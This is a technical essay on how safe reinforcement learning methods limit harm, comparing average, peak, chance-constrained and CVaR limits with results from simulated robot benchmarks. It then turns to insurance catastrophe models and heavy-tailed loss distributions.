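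Engineers may have good reasons to accept the restriction. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* points out that random choices are hard to justify in applications such as self-driving cars, where people expect decisions to be accountable and explainable. A random choice that commits 80% of runs to repeated harm would be even harder to justify.

Using that coin satisfies the cap only because the cap applies to an average. Both policies that reach the expected-peak cap have a peak of 0.5 in 80% of runs, which is above 0.4. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues start with a cap on every state the policy could reach, then switch to the expected peak because the original cap is hard to evaluate and can be too pessimistic. In their example, the switch raises the permitted reward from 4 to 25.7 by allowing most runs to exceed the original limit.

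### Worst-event limits that stay linear

This difficulty is specific to limits on the average peak. A cap that must hold in every run is easy to handle in a small, known system, because it is equivalent to requiring that the expected number of steps above the cap be zero. That expected number is linear in the occupancy measure, and in the example, setting it to zero rules out continuing. In a large or unknown system, it is hard to find out which actions can lead to a violation later.

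Capping the average cost of each step separately also avoids the gap. *Provably Efficient Model-Free Algorithm for MDPs with Peak Constraints* (2020) calls this looser limit a "peak" constraint and relies on the gap being zero, under Slater's condition, for runs of fixed length. In the two-action example, a policy that can depend on the step number could stop with probability 20% at the first step and always continue after that. Its average cost is 0.4 at every step, and it earns 64.8.

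Paternain, Calvo-Fullana and colleagues (2019) replace a worst-event limit with a stricter cumulative one in *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods*. They want a system to stay inside a safe set for a whole run with probability at least $1-\delta$. The chance of ever leaving the set is no more than the expected number of steps spent outside it, so they cap that number at $\delta$. For a run of 100 steps and a 1% risk, the chance of being outside the set must average at most 0.01% per step.

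The replacement keeps the zero gap but can greatly reduce the reward, because a run that spends ten steps outside the set counts ten times. If each continue in the example is an unsafe step and 80% of runs are allowed to be unsafe, a direct limit permits the reward of 64.8, while a cap of 0.8 on the discounted number of unsafe steps brings it back down to 10.08.

### Estimating the peak one step at a time

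Learning programs also need to predict the peak harm from each state. They predict total harm recursively, by adding the harm now to the discounted expected total from the next state. Yu, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Reachability Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, use a similar rule for the peak, taking the larger of the harm now and the peak from the next state onwards. They assume that each action leads to one certain next state, which makes the rule exact. Their method gives each state its own penalty weight, and they prove that it converges to a local optimum, which may not be the best policy overall.

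Mukhopadhyay and colleagues adapt the rule to systems that move at random:

$$Q(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\,c(s) + \gamma \max\big\{c(s),\ \mathbb{E}[V(s')]\big\}.$$

Here $Q(s,a)$ is the estimated peak after taking action $a$ in state $s$, $V(s')$ is the estimate from the next state, and $c(s)$ is the current cost. With $\gamma$ below 1, repeated updates converge to a single answer, but discounting shrinks distant peaks, as it shrinks late costs in a total. The researchers note that $\gamma$ can be 1 when runs have a fixed length, which removes this problem.

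Averaging the future before taking the maximum causes a more serious error. *To the Max* (Veviurko, Böhmer and de Weerdt, 2024) gives an example with rewards that works equally well with costs. Suppose the first step costs 6 and the second costs either 12 or 0, with equal chances. The peak is 12 or 6, so the expected peak is 9. The recursion first averages 12 and 0 to get 6, compares that with the 6 from the first step, and returns 6. If the second step costs 9 or 7 instead, both methods give 8. A controller using the recursion would therefore prefer the first option, although its expected peak is higher, and would accept it under a cap of 7.

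*Lexicographic Multi-Objective Stochastic Shortest Path with Mixed Max-Sum Costs* (Zhang, Muhammetkulyyev and colleagues, 2025) shows that averaging before taking the maximum can make the estimate too low but never too high. Including the running maximum in the state fixes this but makes the problem larger. In the two-action example, the recursion happens to give the correct expected peak, so this error is separate from the duality gap.

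Zhang and colleagues also found that a controller that only minimizes the peak cost may never finish its task. In their grid world, most squares have a cost of 20, and the two gateways to the other side have costs of 90 and 30. Once a robot has incurred a cost of 20, it can circle among the ordinary squares forever without raising its peak. When the researchers added a limit of 200 steps and a penalty of a million for not arriving, the robot crossed by the gateway with the cost of 30.

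### Replacing the price with a switch

To avoid relying on prices, Mukhopadhyay and colleagues minimize whichever of two numbers is larger:

$$\min_\pi \max\left\{\frac{J(\pi)}{\beta},\ V(\pi) - b\right\}.$$

In this surrogate objective, $J$ is again the negative reward, assumed to be between 0 and 1 per step, and $\beta$ is a large constant. If the policy is well over the cap, the second number is larger and training reduces the peak. Once the excess is small enough, the first number is larger and training improves the reward.

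The switch can produce an in-between policy where a penalty weight cannot. In the two-action example, if $J$ is the shortfall from the maximum reward of 80 and $\beta$ is 5,000, the best policy that randomizes at each step has a stopping probability of about 17.9%. It earns a reward of 27.9 and has an expected peak of 0.41, slightly over the cap. Its reward is still far below 64.8, because the surrogate does not give the policy a memory or an initial coin flip.

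The researchers prove that an optimal policy for the surrogate earns at least as much as the best policy within the cap, and exceeds the cap by at most $1/((1-\gamma)\beta)$. Their full method, RP-CRL, evaluates both numbers in the worst case over a range of possible system dynamics, since a simulator never matches the real world exactly. They leave open whether training reaches the optimum.

They tested RP-CRL on two simulated tasks. In CartPole, a cart has to keep a pole upright for up to 500 steps. The cost is the cart's distance from the centre when that distance exceeds 1, and a run that ends before step 450 incurs a cost of 10. The peak cost is capped at 2. They trained RP-CRL with random changes to gravity, then tested it with changes four times as large, and its peak cost was zero. The surrogate trained under normal gravity also stayed within the cap, while a price-based method exceeded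 it and earned less reward in training.

In HalfCheetah, a two-legged robot learns to run, and the limit applies to the amount by which its largest joint torque exceeds 0.5. This excess is capped at 0.1. During training, all the methods stayed within the cap, and the penalty-based method of Yu and colleagues earned more reward than RP-CRL. In tests under altered gravity, RP-CRL kept its peak excess below the cap and earned the most reward.

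These tests provide little evidence about the duality gap. The other method that used Lagrange multipliers limited total harm, so it may have failed in CartPole because it had a different target. Yu and colleagues' method applies multipliers to the peak, and it stayed within the cap in training. Only RP-CRL was trained under varying gravity, which could explain much of its lead when gravity changed. The paper plots its results as curves but doesn't state how many training runs they represent.

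The theoretical guarantee is also weak for CartPole, where $\beta$ was only 25. The paper does not state the discount factor, but at 0.99 the bound would allow the expected peak to exceed the cap of 2 by as much as 4. For HalfCheetah, where $\beta$ was 30,000, the bound would be much tighter, at 0.003. But that task hardly needs a learned limit, because a controller that clips every torque at 0.6 would meet the cap in every run, regardless of gravity.

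## What can still happen under a limit that holds on average?

Every safety limit combines harm within each run and then across runs. Within a run, a designer can add up the harm or take the harm from the worst step. Across runs, the designer can take the average, the probability of exceeding a cap, the average of the worst few per cent of runs, or the single worst run. The two choices are independent, but researchers often call a method "tail-sensitive" or "risk-averse" because of how it combines runs, regardless of whether it measures total harm or the worst step within each run.

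Suppose Systems C and D each do no harm in nine runs out of ten. In the tenth run, C does 1 unit of harm in each of 100 steps, while D does 100 units in a single step.

| | Average over runs | Chance of exceeding 25 | Average of the worst 10% of runs | Worst run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total harm, System C | 10 | 10% | 100 | 100 |
| Total harm, System D | 10 | 10% | 100 | 100 |
| Worst step, System C | 0.1 | 0% | 1 | 1 |
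| Worst step, System D | 10 | 10% | 100 | 100 |

Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, use these totals to show that a policy can meet a cap of 25 on average while one run in ten causes harm of four times the cap. The two rows for total harm are also identical, so no limit on the total can permit System C and forbid System D, however strictly it treats the worst runs.

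### Where the main methods fit

CPO, TRPO-Lagrangian and most other methods for constrained reinforcement learning cap the average total harm. Sauté RL aims to keep the total within its budget in every run. Other methods fall between these two approaches and cap the conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average outcome in a stated worst fraction of runs. WCSAC ("worst-case soft actor-critic") caps the CVaR of the total but, despite its name, doesn't cap the worst event. *Tail-Risk-Safe Monte Carlo Tree Search under PAC-Level Guarantees* (Zhang, Ghosh and Lan, 2025) applies a CVaR cap to a planner that simulates many possible futures before it acts. Canary, from *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (Tangri and Calliess, 2026), limits the probability that the total exceeds a cap.

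Fewer methods limit the harm at the worst step. SCPO and RP-CRL cap its average across runs, and barrier function filters aim to cap it in every run. *Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Subramanian and Paternain, 2023) presents safe policy gradients (SPG), which limit the probability that a run includes an unsafe step.

| | Average | Probability | CVaR | Every run |
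|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total harm | CPO, TRPO-Lagrangian | Canary | WCSAC, the planner of Zhang, Ghosh and Lan | Sauté RL |
| Worst step | SCPO, RP-CRL | SPG | None of the methods discussed here | Barrier function filters |

Some tail-sensitive methods ignore how far a run exceeds its budget. In *SteinGate*, Chemingui, Fan and colleagues (2026) rightly object that an average lets many safe runs offset a rare catastrophe. But their method divides each run's total by the budget and counts anything above 1 as 1, so a run that exceeds the budget by 1% counts the same as one that exceeds it a hundredfold.

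### What each treatment of chance permits

A cap on the average limits how often a given amount of harm can occur. At most one run in ten can reach ten times the cap, because harm is never negative and any more such runs would push the average over the cap. With a cap of 25, one run in ten can total 250, or one run in a thousand can total 25,000.

A chance constraint requires the probability of exceeding a limit to stay below a stated level. It restricts how often runs exceed the limit, but not by how much. Suppose the constraint allows 10% of runs to exceed a total harm of 25. A policy that causes harm of 1,000 in 9% of runs and none in the rest satisfies it, but the average harm is 90, so a cap of 25 on the average would forbid the policy.

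CVaR also depends on the size of the worst outcomes. For a total cost $C$ and a worst fraction $\alpha$, it is

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha(C) = \min_\eta \left( \eta + \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(C-\eta,\,0)\big] \right).$$

The threshold $\eta$ that gives the minimum separates the worst fraction of runs from the rest, and the second term adds the average excess above it, divided by $\alpha$. In the example, $\eta$ is 0 and the average excess is 90, so with $\alpha = 0.1$ the CVaR is 900. A policy that keeps its CVaR at or below 25 also keeps its average at or below 25, and at most 10% of its runs exceed 25.

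CVaR is still an average, so a cap on it can permit a disaster that is rare enough. If one run in 10,000 goes wrong and the rest do no harm, a cap of 25 on the average permits a total harm of 250,000 in that run, while the same cap on the CVaR of the worst 10% permits 25,000. When harm occurs in fewer than 10% of runs, this CVaR cap is equivalent to a cap on the average that is ten times stricter.

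### Bounding the chance of any violation

A chance constraint on a whole run is a limit on the largest violation in that run. *Event Constrained Programming* (2025) rewrites a requirement that many conditions all hold as an equivalent requirement on the largest violation among them. Engineers often limit the average number of violations instead of the probability of at least one, to avoid optimizing a maximum.

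Let $U_t$ be 1 if step $t$ is unsafe and 0 if it is safe. A run contains a violation if the largest $U_t$ is 1. Since the maximum never exceeds the sum, taking averages over runs gives

$$P(\text{any unsafe step}) = \mathbb{E}\left[\max_t U_t\right] \le \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t U_t\right] = \sum_t P(U_t = 1).$$

By Boole's inequality, the probability that a run contains an unsafe step is no greater than the expected number of unsafe steps, whether or not the steps are independent. If the expected number is at most 0.05, then at most 5% of runs contain an unsafe step. Ono and colleagues limited the expected number instead of the probability in 2015 to plan robotic space exploration. The stricter cumulative limit of Paternain and colleagues also relies on this inequality.

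The designer can also divide the permitted risk among the steps. In *Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Online Risk Allocation and Feedback Gain Selection* (2026), each condition gets its own share, and the shares cannot total more than the risk permitted for the whole run. Equal shares are the usual choice, according to *Event Constrained Programming*, because searching for better ones typically makes the problem intractable. Even the best shares tend to be too cautious.

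How much the bound wastes depends on how violations cluster. If $N$ is the number of unsafe steps in a run, then

$$\mathbb{E}[N] = P(N \ge 1) \times \mathbb{E}[N \mid N \ge 1].$$

The bound overstates the probability of a violation by a factor equal to the average number of unsafe steps in an unsafe run. If each of 100 steps independently has a 0.1% chance of being unsafe, the true probability of a violation is 9.5% and the bound gives 10%. System C has 100 unsafe steps in one run out of ten. Its expected count is 10, which is useless as a bound because a probability can't exceed 1. Using the bound to enforce a 10% chance constraint would allow System C such a run only once in a thousand runs.

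Power engineers face the same problem when they limit many voltages or power flows at once. *Efficient Relaxations for Joint Chance Constrained AC Optimal Power Flow* (2016) attributes the looseness to overlapping violations, which the sum counts several times. *Chance Constraint Tuning for Optimal Power Flow* (2020) adds that the results are especially cautious when some constraints are perfectly correlated. For example, if two lines always overload together, the sum counts the same risk twice.

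A different flaw of the exact constraint is that it doesn't limit how long a run stays unsafe. *Computing Optimal Joint Chance Constrained Control Policies* (2023) compares it with the Boole version on a simulated vehicle that should avoid a restricted area, with both policies tuned to be safe in 90% of runs. Under the exact constraint, a vehicle that had entered the area kept driving through it, because the run already counted as unsafe and more time inside made no difference. The Boole version caps the expected number of unsafe steps, so every further step counts. This count can overestimate the probability of an unsafe run, but capping it favors policies that leave the area.

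### What the probability limit gains

Chen and colleagues work out how much reward the Boole version gives up. For runs of $T+1$ steps and a permitted risk $\delta$, they compare three limits. The strictest allows at most $\delta$ unsafe steps per run on average. Every policy that meets it also meets the chance constraint, which allows at most a fraction $\delta$ of runs to contain an unsafe step. Every policy that meets the chance constraint also meets the loosest limit, an average of $\delta(T+1)$ unsafe steps per run, because no run can have more than $T+1$. With 100 steps and a risk of 5%, the strictest limit is an average of 0.05 unsafe steps per run and the loosest is 5.

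Let $P$ be the best reward under the chance constraint and $\hat P$ the best reward under the strict cap. They prove that

$$\hat P \le P \le \hat P + \hat\lambda\,\delta\,\frac{T}{T+1},$$

where $\hat\lambda$ is the best Lagrange multiplier for the strict cap, measured in reward per unit of the share of the run spent unsafe. If $\hat\lambda$ is 200 in the example, the chance constraint can earn at most 9.9 more. The gap disappears when $\delta$ is zero, since both limits then forbid every violation. It can be large when safety is hard to achieve, because $\hat\lambda$ is then high. The theorem assumes that the learning program can represent any policy. The same quantity also bounds the duality gap for the chance constraint, so using a price loses only a limited amount.

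Learning under the chance constraint requires estimating how each action changes the probability of a fully safe run. The simplest SPG estimate gets no information about safety from a run with even one violation. A better version estimates, at each step, the probability of staying safe from then on, so it can also use the safe steps before a violation.

Chen and colleagues tested this version against a cumulative limit. In the lunar lander task, a spacecraft has to land without ever exceeding a set speed. In PointGoal1 and CarGoal1, a simulated robot has to reach a goal while avoiding hazards.

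| Task | Measure | No safety limit | Cumulative limit | Chance constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lunar lander | Safety | 84.3% | 89.0% | 95.3% |
| PointGoal1 | Safety | 80.6% | 89.4% | 94.3% |
| PointGoal1 | Reward | 14.8 | 5.6 | 6.8 |
| CarGoal1 | Safety | 79.9% | 89.4% | 99.1% |
| CarGoal1 | Reward | 17.7 | 7.9 | 14.6 |

The chance constraint was safer in all three tasks, but the learning algorithms also differed. In the lunar lander, the simplest SPG estimate got about the same reward as the cumulative method and was safe in 93.3% of runs. This is probably the fairest comparison, and it shows a smaller gain. The reward difference in PointGoal1 is well within the variation between training runs.

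In the lunar lander, the cumulative method was safe in 89.0% of runs, below the target of 95%. The theorem cannot explain this shortfall, because any policy that met the strict cap would have been safe in at least 95% of runs. Either the method missed the cap, or the researchers gave it a looser one.

### From theory to real robots

In November 2026, Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues extended the theory in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* and tried it on hardware. At each step, their method picks the policy update that satisfies the safety limit and is closest to the one that would most improve reward. They prove that, with high probability, violations during training stay within a margin that depends on the bias of the program's estimates and the number of runs it samples. The result covers both limits on average totals and chance constraints.

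In practice, the chance constraint tended to stall learning, possibly because a single safe-or-unsafe verdict per run gives little information. The researchers trained their robots with a cumulative substitute. It adds a penalty of $1 - \delta/(T+1)$ for each unsafe step and gives a credit of up to $\delta/(T+1)$ for each safe one, with a smaller credit near the edge of the safe set. These credits add up to at most $\delta$ per run and only express the permitted risk, so they don't raise the concern that credits for avoided harm normally would.

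They also found that discounting worked better, though it weakens the guarantee. Their humanoid's policy acted 50 times a second for 10 seconds, or 500 steps. By their formula, a discount factor of 0.99 over that many steps would multiply the guaranteed limit on risk by about 30, turning a nominal 1% into about 30%. A tighter cap can restore the original guarantee, but it makes the policy more cautious.

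The humanoid learned to walk, squat and crawl within limits on its posture, and a small drone learned to avoid moving obstacles. In simulation, far fewer of their runs contained a violation than under ordinary training. In the squatting task, the method beat CPO on both safety and reward. Ordinary training with a well-chosen penalty did about as well, but the right penalty varied from task to task. Mestres and colleagues acknowledge that the experiments did not meet some of the theory's assumptions, including the required number of runs. The experiments are good evidence for the training method, but the robots didn't learn under the chance constraint that the theory covers.

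### Why rare breaches are hard to learn from

If a rule permits 2% of runs to exceed the cap, a batch of 100 runs will contain about two breaches. An estimate of the breach rate from that count has a standard error of roughly 70% of the true rate. Tangri and Calliess show that the problem gets worse as the permitted probability falls, both for methods that count breaches and for methods that estimate CVaR from the worst runs.

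Their own method, Canary, uses every run. It estimates the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of the total cost, then applies Cantelli's inequality, which bounds the chance of reaching the cap $\ell$ whenever $\mu$ is below it:

$$P(C \ge \ell) \le \frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2 + (\ell - \mu)^2}.$$

If harm has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 5, the probability that it exceeds a cap of 25 is at most 10%, whatever the shape of its distribution. If the distribution is a bell curve, the probability is about 0.1%. Methods commonly assume a bell curve, as the original WCSAC does. In one of the Canary tests, assuming a bell curve led to an underestimate of the chance of a breach by a factor of two million.

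Tangri and Calliess allowed breaches in 2% of runs and trained each method 30 times on each of three simulated tasks. Canary met this limit in 100%, 87% and 87% of the trainings, while a method that limits CVaR met it in 0%, 87% and 53%. Meeting the limit lowered Canary's reward, which was 81 on the first task, compared with 123 for the CVaR method and 1,321 for an unconstrained method. The first task limits the energy drawn from a battery, a harm for which the total is the right measure.

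### How bad the worst tenth of runs can be

In October 2026, Tetteh and Fleming measured the tail under several standard methods in Safety-Gymnasium, a widely used set of simulated tasks. Runs lasted up to 1,000 steps, and the budget for the total cost was 25. They tested each trained policy on 100 new runs and averaged the total cost of the ten runs with the highest cost. They call a policy "tail-safe" if that average is no more than 25.

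The experiments began with five algorithms designed to limit average total harm. Three, with "Lagrangian" in their names, adjust the penalty for harm. The other two, CPO and FOCOPS, restrict how each update changes the policy. Each algorithm had to steer a robot to goals or buttons without entering hazardous areas.

| Task | Method | Multiple of budget | Worst 10% | Average cost | Reward | Training runs |
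|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | TRPO-Lagrangian | 4.4 | 110 | 47 | 25.7 | 3 |
| PointGoal1 | SAC-Lagrangian | 4.6 | 116 | 48 | 25.4 | 3 |
| PointGoal1 | FOCOPS | 5.4 | 134 | 52 | 25.4 | 3 |
| PointGoal1 | CPO | 5.6 | 139 | 19 | 2.9 | 3 |
| PointGoal1 | PPO-Lagrangian | 9.2 | 229 | 55 | 10.2 | 4 |
| PointButton1 | FOCOPS | 9.8 | 246 | 86 | 11.1 | 3 |
| PointButton1 | TRPO-Lagrangian | 14.1 | 353 | 79 | 5.2 | 2 |
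| PointGoal2 | TRPO-Lagrangian | 14.0 | 350 | 87 | 7.9 | 3 |
| PointGoal2 | SAC-Lagrangian | 18.2 | 455 | 51 | 0.0 | 1 |

None of the nine results was tail-safe. The worst tenth of runs used between 4.4 and 18.2 times the budget, though the highest figure comes from a single training run. Eight of the nine also broke the limit on the average. Those eight show that the algorithms failed to enforce their limit, which is a different problem from a limit that permits bad runs.

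Only CPO met the cap on average. Its mean cost was 19, but its tail, the average over its worst ten runs, was 139. Those ten runs account for almost three quarters of all its cost, and the other ninety averaged less than 6. In a later test on PointPush1, where the robot has to push a box, SAC-Lagrangian had a mean cost of 8 and a tail of 76. Its reward was about zero, so it wasn't doing the task.

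Next, Tetteh and Fleming tried four stricter kinds of constraint on PointGoal1:

- a gate that pursues reward only in states from which the program predicts it can stay safe;
- the remaining budget as part of the state, as in Sauté RL;
- a price on cost that rises with the CVaR of recent runs or a similar measure;
- a separate prediction of the worst costs for each state and action.

All four failed in the same way. As the penalties grew, the reward fell towards zero while the tail stayed above about 130. None of the 17 policies tested in full was tail-safe, including one trained without any limit. The two approaches that use CVaR also failed on PointButton1, where the tail stayed between 200 and 420. Most of these settings had only one training run, but the pattern held across 38 runs.

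This casts doubt on whether a better-chosen limit will solve the problem, because the gate already uses a worst-step estimate and the remaining budget targets every run. The researchers suggest that the hazards may lie where the robot needs to go, but they did not isolate the cause.

### Tasks where the tail was controllable

The results were much better on four locomotion tasks, in which a simulated body earns reward for moving but incurs a cost of 1 at every step where it exceeds a speed limit. On these tasks, Tetteh and Fleming used OQ-SAC, which penalizes the worst predicted costs and, while collecting data, favours actions that might be both rewarding and safe.

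| Task | OQ-SAC: reward | OQ-SAC: worst 10% | SAC-Lagrangian: reward | SAC-Lagrangian: worst 10% | PPO-Lagrangian: reward | PPO-Lagrangian: worst 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 2,868 | 0 | 3,255 | 597 | 3,146 | 581 |
| Hopper | 877 | 1.0 | 1,164 | 97 | 517 | 18 |
| Ant | 2,656 | 0.9 | 2,909 | 6.1 | 171 | 15 |
| Walker2d | 1,617 | 10.7 | 1,273 | 6.8 | 551 | 54 |

OQ-SAC was tail-safe in every training run on three of the tasks and in four of five runs on Walker2d, where the fifth reached 28.3. A version that penalized only the average cost was also tail-safe on HalfCheetah and Hopper, the only two tasks where the researchers tried it, so the tail penalty was not essential there.

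A stricter cap on the average could also work. The average over the worst tenth of runs can be at most ten times the average over all runs, so an overall average of 2.5 or less guarantees a tail average of 25 or less. In practice, SAC-Lagrangian met the tail limit with looser caps, using a training target of 10 on HalfCheetah and 5 on Hopper, though each result comes from one training run.

Whether individual runs stay within budget seems to depend on whether a policy can reliably do the task safely. OQ-SAC stayed within budget in every HalfCheetah run with a high reward, but in only 7% of its runs on PointButton1. The HalfCheetah robot can usually obey its speed limit by running a little slower, while no such simple adjustment gets a robot safely through PointButton1's crowded field of hazards.

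Tetteh and Fleming tested this idea by changing the number of hazards in PointGoal1. The tail rose from 41 with one hazard to 82 with four, 177 with eight and 397 with sixteen. The exception was two hazards, where the tail was 116 and the reward was negative. Each setting had only one training run, and none was tail-safe, so the experiment doesn't establish a cause or show at what number of hazards control becomes possible.

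The result with two hazards shows how a chance constraint and CVaR can disagree. A chance constraint would favour it over the result with one hazard, because 94% of its runs stayed within budget, compared with 90%. But the six unsafe runs with two hazards must have averaged at least 177, while the ten with one hazard averaged 41.

The tail was controllable in every locomotion task and in no navigation task, so some other difference between the two groups could explain the result. Each tail estimate comes from ten test runs, and most results come from three training runs. OQ-SAC also used a penalty weight chosen separately for each task.

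### Counting unsafe steps is not measuring severity

A cost of 139 in these navigation tasks mostly reflects how long the robot spent in hazards, not the severity of any one accident. The simulator adds a fixed cost for each type of violation at each step, so a step spent clipping the edge of a hazard adds as much as one spent driving through its centre. The highest-cost navigation runs built up violations over much of their length, as System C does, and the benchmark could not reveal a system like System D.

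The lunar lander test has the same limitation, because a run is unsafe whether its speed is slightly or far over the limit. When each type of violation has a fixed cost per step, the worst step has the same cost however severe the violation is, so a worst-step limit can only allow that type of violation or forbid it. A cost that grows with the harm would be more informative, like the one in the SCPO tests, which depended on how far the robot had gone into a hazard.

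Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024), in *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, try to recover some of the information an average leaves out with a measure called expected maximum consecutive cost steps. They divide the longest unbroken series of unsafe steps in each run by the length of the run. They then take the highest value in each batch of training runs and average these values across batches, sometimes using only the worst 10%. In their example, two paths have similar total costs, but one has eight unsafe steps in a row and the other has no more than three.

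The measure can distinguish between methods with similar total costs. In one task, CPO and WCSAC both had an average cost of 0.11 per step during training, but in the last third of training CPO scored 0.20 on this measure and WCSAC scored 0.50. CPO scored lower even though each of its batches had ten runs and WCSAC's had one, which gave CPO more chances of a high maximum.

But a low score does not mean that a policy is safe. In another task, TRPO-Lagrangian had the lowest score of five methods in the last third of training, yet its final policy had a cost of 9.4 per run, above the limit of 5. It had learned to cross the forbidden zone by the shortest path. Eckel and colleagues therefore recommend reading the score alongside the total cost.

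The score also measures the duration of violations rather than their severity. In a run of 1,000 steps, System C's 100 consecutive unsafe steps would score 0.1, while System D's single disaster would score 0.001, the lowest possible score for a run of that length with any violation.

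## When does one event make up most of the total?

One event can make up most of a year's harm only if some events are much more severe than others. Insurers need to know how likely such a year is, because a company that can pay a thousand ordinary claims may not survive one hurricane. They usually describe a year's losses with the collective risk model, in which the number of events $N$ is random and each event has a random severity $X_i$. The severities follow the same distribution and are independent of each other and of $N$. *Notes on Using Property Catastrophe Model Results* (Homer and Li, 2017) calls this convenient but probably an oversimplification.

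In this model, the expected total is the average number of events times the average severity. Ten events a year with an average severity of 11 give an expected total of 110. The total is the same whether every severity is close to 11 or most are near 2 and a rare one is in the thousands.

### One curve for the largest event and one for the total

The occurrence exceedance probability, $O(x)$, is the chance that the largest event of the year exceeds $x$. The aggregate exceedance probability, $A(x)$, is the chance that the year's total exceeds $x$:

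$$O(x) = P(M > x), \qquad A(x) = P(S > x).$$

Homer and Li illustrate the difference with four simulated years. One year has no losses, two have a single loss of 100, and one has losses of 500 and 300. No single loss exceeds 500, so $O(500)$ is zero. The total exceeds 500 in one year out of four, so $A(500)$ is 25%. Without the loss of 300, the two curves would be identical.

Modellers often assume that events arrive independently at a constant average rate of $\rho$ per year, which gives $N$ a Poisson distribution. Let $G(x)$ be the chance that one event's severity exceeds $x$. The number of events above $x$ is then also Poisson, with mean $\rho\,G(x)$, and the chance of having none is $e^{-\rho G(x)}$. Therefore

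$$O(x) = 1 - e^{-\rho G(x)}.$$

The formula for the total is longer because it has to cover every possible number of events:

$$A(x) = \sum_{n=1}^{\infty} e^{-\rho}\,\frac{\rho^n}{n!}\,P(X_1 + \dots + X_n > x).$$

Reinsurers, the companies that insure insurers, sell cover on both bases. Albrecher and Beirlant (2025), in *Statistics of Extremes for the Insurance Industry*, give the payments under each contract. The insurer bears losses up to a retention $R$, and the reinsurer pays the excess up to a limit $L$:

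$$\text{per event: } \sum_{i=1}^{N} \min\{\max(X_i - R,\,0),\,L\}, \qquad \text{on the total: } \min\{\max(S - R,\,0),\,L\}.$$

System A has 300 incidents of 0.5 each, and System B has one incident of 80. If $L$ is large, a per-event contract with a retention of 10 pays nothing for System A and 70 for System B. A contract on the total with a retention of 100 pays 50 for System A and nothing for System B.

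*Exceedance Probability in Catastrophe Modeling* (2021) uses the curve $O(x)$ for contracts that cover each event and $A(x)$ for contracts that cover the total. Insurers typically buy catastrophe cover per event, according to the documentation of Aggregate, a software library for actuaries. Homer and Li report that AM Best, a rating agency, also asks insurers for the loss that the year's worst windstorm would exceed once in 100 years and the loss that the year's worst earthquake would exceed once in 250 years.

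### The single big jump

When severities are heavy-tailed, the two curves meet at high levels. For large $x$,

$$P(S > x) \approx P(M > x) \approx \rho\,G(x).$$

A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding $x$ falls more slowly than any exponential as $x$ grows. The standard example is the Pareto distribution, for which $G(x) = x^{-a}$ when the smallest possible severity is 1. A smaller exponent $a$ means a heavier tail. Denisov, Foss and Korshunov (2008), in *Asymptotics of randomly stopped sums in the presence of heavy tails*, prove the result for the total under conditions that cover the Pareto and log-normal distributions. They call the intuition the principle of one big jump, meaning that a huge total most likely comes from one huge event, with all the others relatively small.

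One event can make up most of a year's total because two large events in the same year are much rarer than one very large event. With a Pareto exponent of 1.1, the chance that a given event exceeds 1,000 is about 1 in 2,000. The chance that two given events both exceed 500 is about 1 in 870,000, more than 400 times smaller.

This fails for light tails, such as an exponential distribution with mean 11, where $G(x) = e^{-x/11}$. The chance that two events both exceed 500 is then $e^{-500/11} \times e^{-500/11}$, which equals the chance that a single event exceeds 1,000. Two events can also reach 1,000 in many other ways, such as 300 and 700, so their total exceeds 1,000 about 92 times as often as a single event does. For heavy tails, this ratio approaches 2 as the threshold grows, because either of the two events can be the large one.

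*Clustering of large deviations events in heavy-tailed moving average processes* (2025) calls the light-tailed pattern a "conspiracy", because all the random inputs shift together, and the heavy-tailed pattern a "catastrophe". *When social influence promotes the wisdom of crowds* (2020) applies the same idea to averages. An unexpectedly high average probably comes from one enormous value if the values are heavy-tailed, and from most values being higher than usual if they are light-tailed.

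The principle can fail when the number of events is heavy-tailed, because a huge total can then also come from very many ordinary events. Denisov and colleagues add a second term for that possibility. The principle can also fail when severities depend on each other, as *On Sums of Conditionally Independent Subexponential Random Variables* (2008) points out. For example, a shared software fault might cause ten losses of 100 in the same year. Catastrophe reinsurance deals with this by treating all claims from one cause as one event.

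### Two systems with the same expected total

Suppose two systems each cause an average of ten events a year, with an average severity of 11. Severities follow a Pareto distribution with exponent 1.1 and minimum 1 in the first system, and an exponential distribution in the second.

| Level $x$ | Pareto: some event above $x$ | Pareto: total above $x$ | Exponential: some event above $x$ | Exponential: total above $x$ |
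|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 2.3% | about 3% | 1 in 740 million | 0.9% |
| 1,000 | 0.50% | 0.54% | $3 \times 10^{-39}$ | $6 \times 10^{-20}$ |
| 10,000 | 0.040% | 0.040% | effectively zero | effectively zero |

In the Pareto system, the chance that the total exceeds 1,000 is only slightly higher than the chance that a single event does. In the exponential system, both chances are negligible, but the total is about $10^{19}$ times more likely to exceed 1,000 than a single event is. If the total did exceed 1,000, the year would probably have about 30 events averaging 33.

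For the Pareto system, limits on the worst event and on the total are therefore almost the same rule if each caps the probability of exceeding 1,000. The documentation of Aggregate says that for thick-tailed severities and rare enough years, the total contains no more information than the largest event. The equivalence holds only at levels far above an ordinary year's total. At 250, the two probabilities differ by about a quarter.

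Both systems would meet a cap of 110 on the expected total, even though one has an event above 1,000 about once every 200 years and the other almost never does. A cap on CVaR, the average over a worst fraction of years, could rule out the first system and allow the second.

The Pareto system's expected total is also hard to check. Half of it comes from events above 1,000, and a 20-year record has about a 90% chance of containing none. An inspector who averaged such a record would probably find a total well below 110 and might approve an over-budget system.

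Even with heavy tails, one event does not necessarily make up most of an ordinary year's total. *Exceedance Probability in Catastrophe Modeling* simulates ten years with ten losses each, using a Pareto-type distribution with exponent 3. The largest loss makes up 21% to 47% of each year's total, and its share is highest in the worst year.

### When the expected total is infinite

The average of a Pareto distribution with minimum 1 and exponent $a$ is $a/(a-1)$ when $a$ is above 1. It is 11 for an exponent of 1.1 and 101 for 1.01. At an exponent of 1 or less, the average is infinite. With $a = 0.7$, for example, an event ten times as severe is five times as rare. Each tenfold range of severities therefore adds twice as much expected harm as the range below it, and the sum grows without limit.

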